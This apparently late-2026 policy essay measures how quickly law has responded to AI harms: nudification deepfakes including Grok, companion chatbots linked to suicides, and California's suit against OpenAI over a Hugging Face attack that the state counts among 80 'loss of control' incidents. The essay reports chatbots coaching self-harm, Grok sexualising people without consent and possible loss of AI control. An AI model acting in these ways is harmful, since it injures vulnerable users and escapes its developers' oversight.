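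In the United States, states have written most of the rules and the federal government has tried to override them. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in July 2025, after the California Attorney General and others objected. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, and SB 53 and SB 243 took effect three weeks later. But a company that expects Congress or a court to cancel a rule has less reason to spend money complying with it.

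### From DeepNude to Grok

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In June 2019 Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The app's maker withdrew it the next day, but copies and imitations spread. How long the law took to respond depends on which of these dates is used as the starting point and which law is counted as the response.

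| Rule | Whom it restrains | In force | Time since December 2017 | Time since DeepNude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's ban on malicious sharing | People who share images | July 2019 | 1 year 7 months | 5 days |
| English offence of sharing without consent | People who share images | January 2024 | 6 years 2 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Take It Down Act: offences | People who publish images | May 2025 | 7 years 5 months | 5 years 11 months |
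| Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours | Platforms | May 2026 | 8 years 5 months | 6 years 11 months |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Companies that supply the systems | December 2026 | 9 years | 7 years 5 months |

Virginia was so quick because its legislators had extended an existing law on intimate photographs before DeepNude appeared. But prosecutors there have to prove malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, so the law might not cover someone who shares a fake for fun. Later laws require prosecutors to prove less. Under the English offence, they no longer have to prove that the sharer wanted to cause distress. For fake images of adults, the Take It Down Act requires proof of either intent to harm or actual harm.

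The first rules targeted malicious users, and the last targeted the companies that supply the tools. In the meantime, older laws covered some of the harm. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of 16 nudifying websites, and several of the sites shut down. The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, 11 months after its criminal provisions took effect.

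Some relevant laws were already in place by the end of 2025, when users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images the group examined contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok's images included at least 23,000 of child sexual abuse.

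The first official responses came quickly, with Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok within about two weeks. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, ten months after the relevant duties on illegal content had taken effect. Two days later, X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open, and the UK Information Commissioner began another, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. A Reuters investigation cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) found that Grok still sexualised people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

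Final decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, had not reached even a provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content to move faster. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes, about nine months after the scandal began.

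The European Commission's investigation of Grok is also unresolved. It rests on the Digital Services Act. Since August 2023, the Act has required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, but X decided what to assess. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that in one X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Act's first fine, €120 million against X over other matters, followed a two-year investigation. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government is now supporting X's attempt to have a court annul the fine.

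The EU's new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers must include adequate technical safeguards even if they built the system for another purpose, so the ban can cover a general image generator like Grok as well as a nudifying app.

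On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but Vergnolle fairly asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The new ban helps against companies that supply a nudifying app without running a large platform, but X already had a duty to reduce this risk, and there the delay has been in enforcement.

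### Chatbots and self-harm

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after talking for weeks with a chatbot on an app called Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

New York was the first American state to respond with a specific law. Since November 2025 it has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to publish such a procedure, refer users to crisis services, and remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

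New York's law took effect two years and seven months after the Belgian report, one year and eight months after Setzer's death, and just over a year after Garcia's suit. The shortest interval is the least informative because it starts when a family sued rather than when the harm became known.

In February 2023, before the Belgian man's death became public, Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It relied on general privacy law that had applied since 2018. The authority did not fine Replika's developer until 2025, so whether it acted quickly depends on whether one counts the block or the fine.

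Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. According to the law firm Katten, the Act excludes a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The Act covered Grok's images because people shared them on a social network, but it might not cover a private conversation about suicide with a simple companion app.

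Courts have resolved less than the number of lawsuits suggests. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the boy's death. The ruling still gave later families an example of a judge applying product liability to a chatbot. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that one couple has since brought such a claim over a version of Gemini on school laptops, alleging that it coached their 13-year-old daughter on a suicide plan.

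Many of the other suits rely on negligence, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. State governments have mostly used consumer protection law. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more followed on 14 October, each in a separate state court, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

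Consumer protection law suits the states because they can challenge a company's assurances about its chatbot without proving that a conversation caused a particular death, which is difficult when the person was already ill. Claims under this law can also be expensive for defendants. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the states' suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But a company could in principle comply by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer. SB 243 is better in this respect because it prescribes what a company must do. It also makes it hard for a company to call suicidal users unforeseeable, since the company has a legal duty to prepare for them.

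### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta's suit alleges that the company is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the state also seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law.

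Bonta accuses OpenAI of something close to recklessness, alleging that it "knowingly" developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). What OpenAI knew also matters for the nuisance claim. To win its case against makers of lead paint, California had to show that they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June could therefore be important evidence.

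Public nuisance has been in California's Civil Code since 1872, which supports the argument that existing law can handle AI. Bonta filed the suit less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. He had been slower to confront the company over chatbots. In September 2025, after the Raine family sued, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

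OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may persuade a judge that the problem is difficult, but a practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them. OpenAI's better argument may be that it published detailed reports and invited outside investigators. If those reports become the main evidence against it, other companies may be less willing to publish their own.

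The suit also has weak points. Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents of "loss of control", but the news report that Bot Mutiny summarises doesn't explain what the others were. The state will have to show a danger to the public, but the known victims were technology companies. A case about testing in mid-2026 could also last for years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced every model involved.

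### When the law would have caught up

Judging the law's speed by the date a statute took effect is generous, because when the images stop matters more to the people in them. A regulator could test the ten most popular nudification sites from inside the EU every month and publish how many load. The law would have caught up if nine of the ten stayed unreachable for a year and their replacements disappeared within days.

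For a scandal on the scale of Grok's, a reasonable target would be a binding interim order within two weeks and a final decision within a year. Indonesia and Malaysia have shown that an order can come that quickly, though they blocked the whole service, a crude remedy that a careful court might not allow. Ofcom and the Commission have until January 2027 to meet the one-year target.

Chatbots need a different measure because regulators can't see private conversations. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send California annual reports that include how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures would be more useful if independent researchers could check them and compare what happened to users before and after a company changed its model. For patients injured by a wrong dose, the test would be whether they can get compensation within a couple of years without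 first having to prove what the developer knew. The EU's new directive may pass that test, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Rules also have to cover the systems in use when they take effect. At the rates METR measured, the length of tasks AI agents could complete doubled about six times between the Belgian report and the start of SB 243. A duty that names a particular feature, such as a reminder every three hours, may be out of date well before a court first interprets it. A duty to take reasonable care lasts longer, but it leaves companies unsure what to do until a judge decides a case. Legislators could combine the two kinds of duty by putting the general one in the statute and letting a regulator revise the specific tests every few months.
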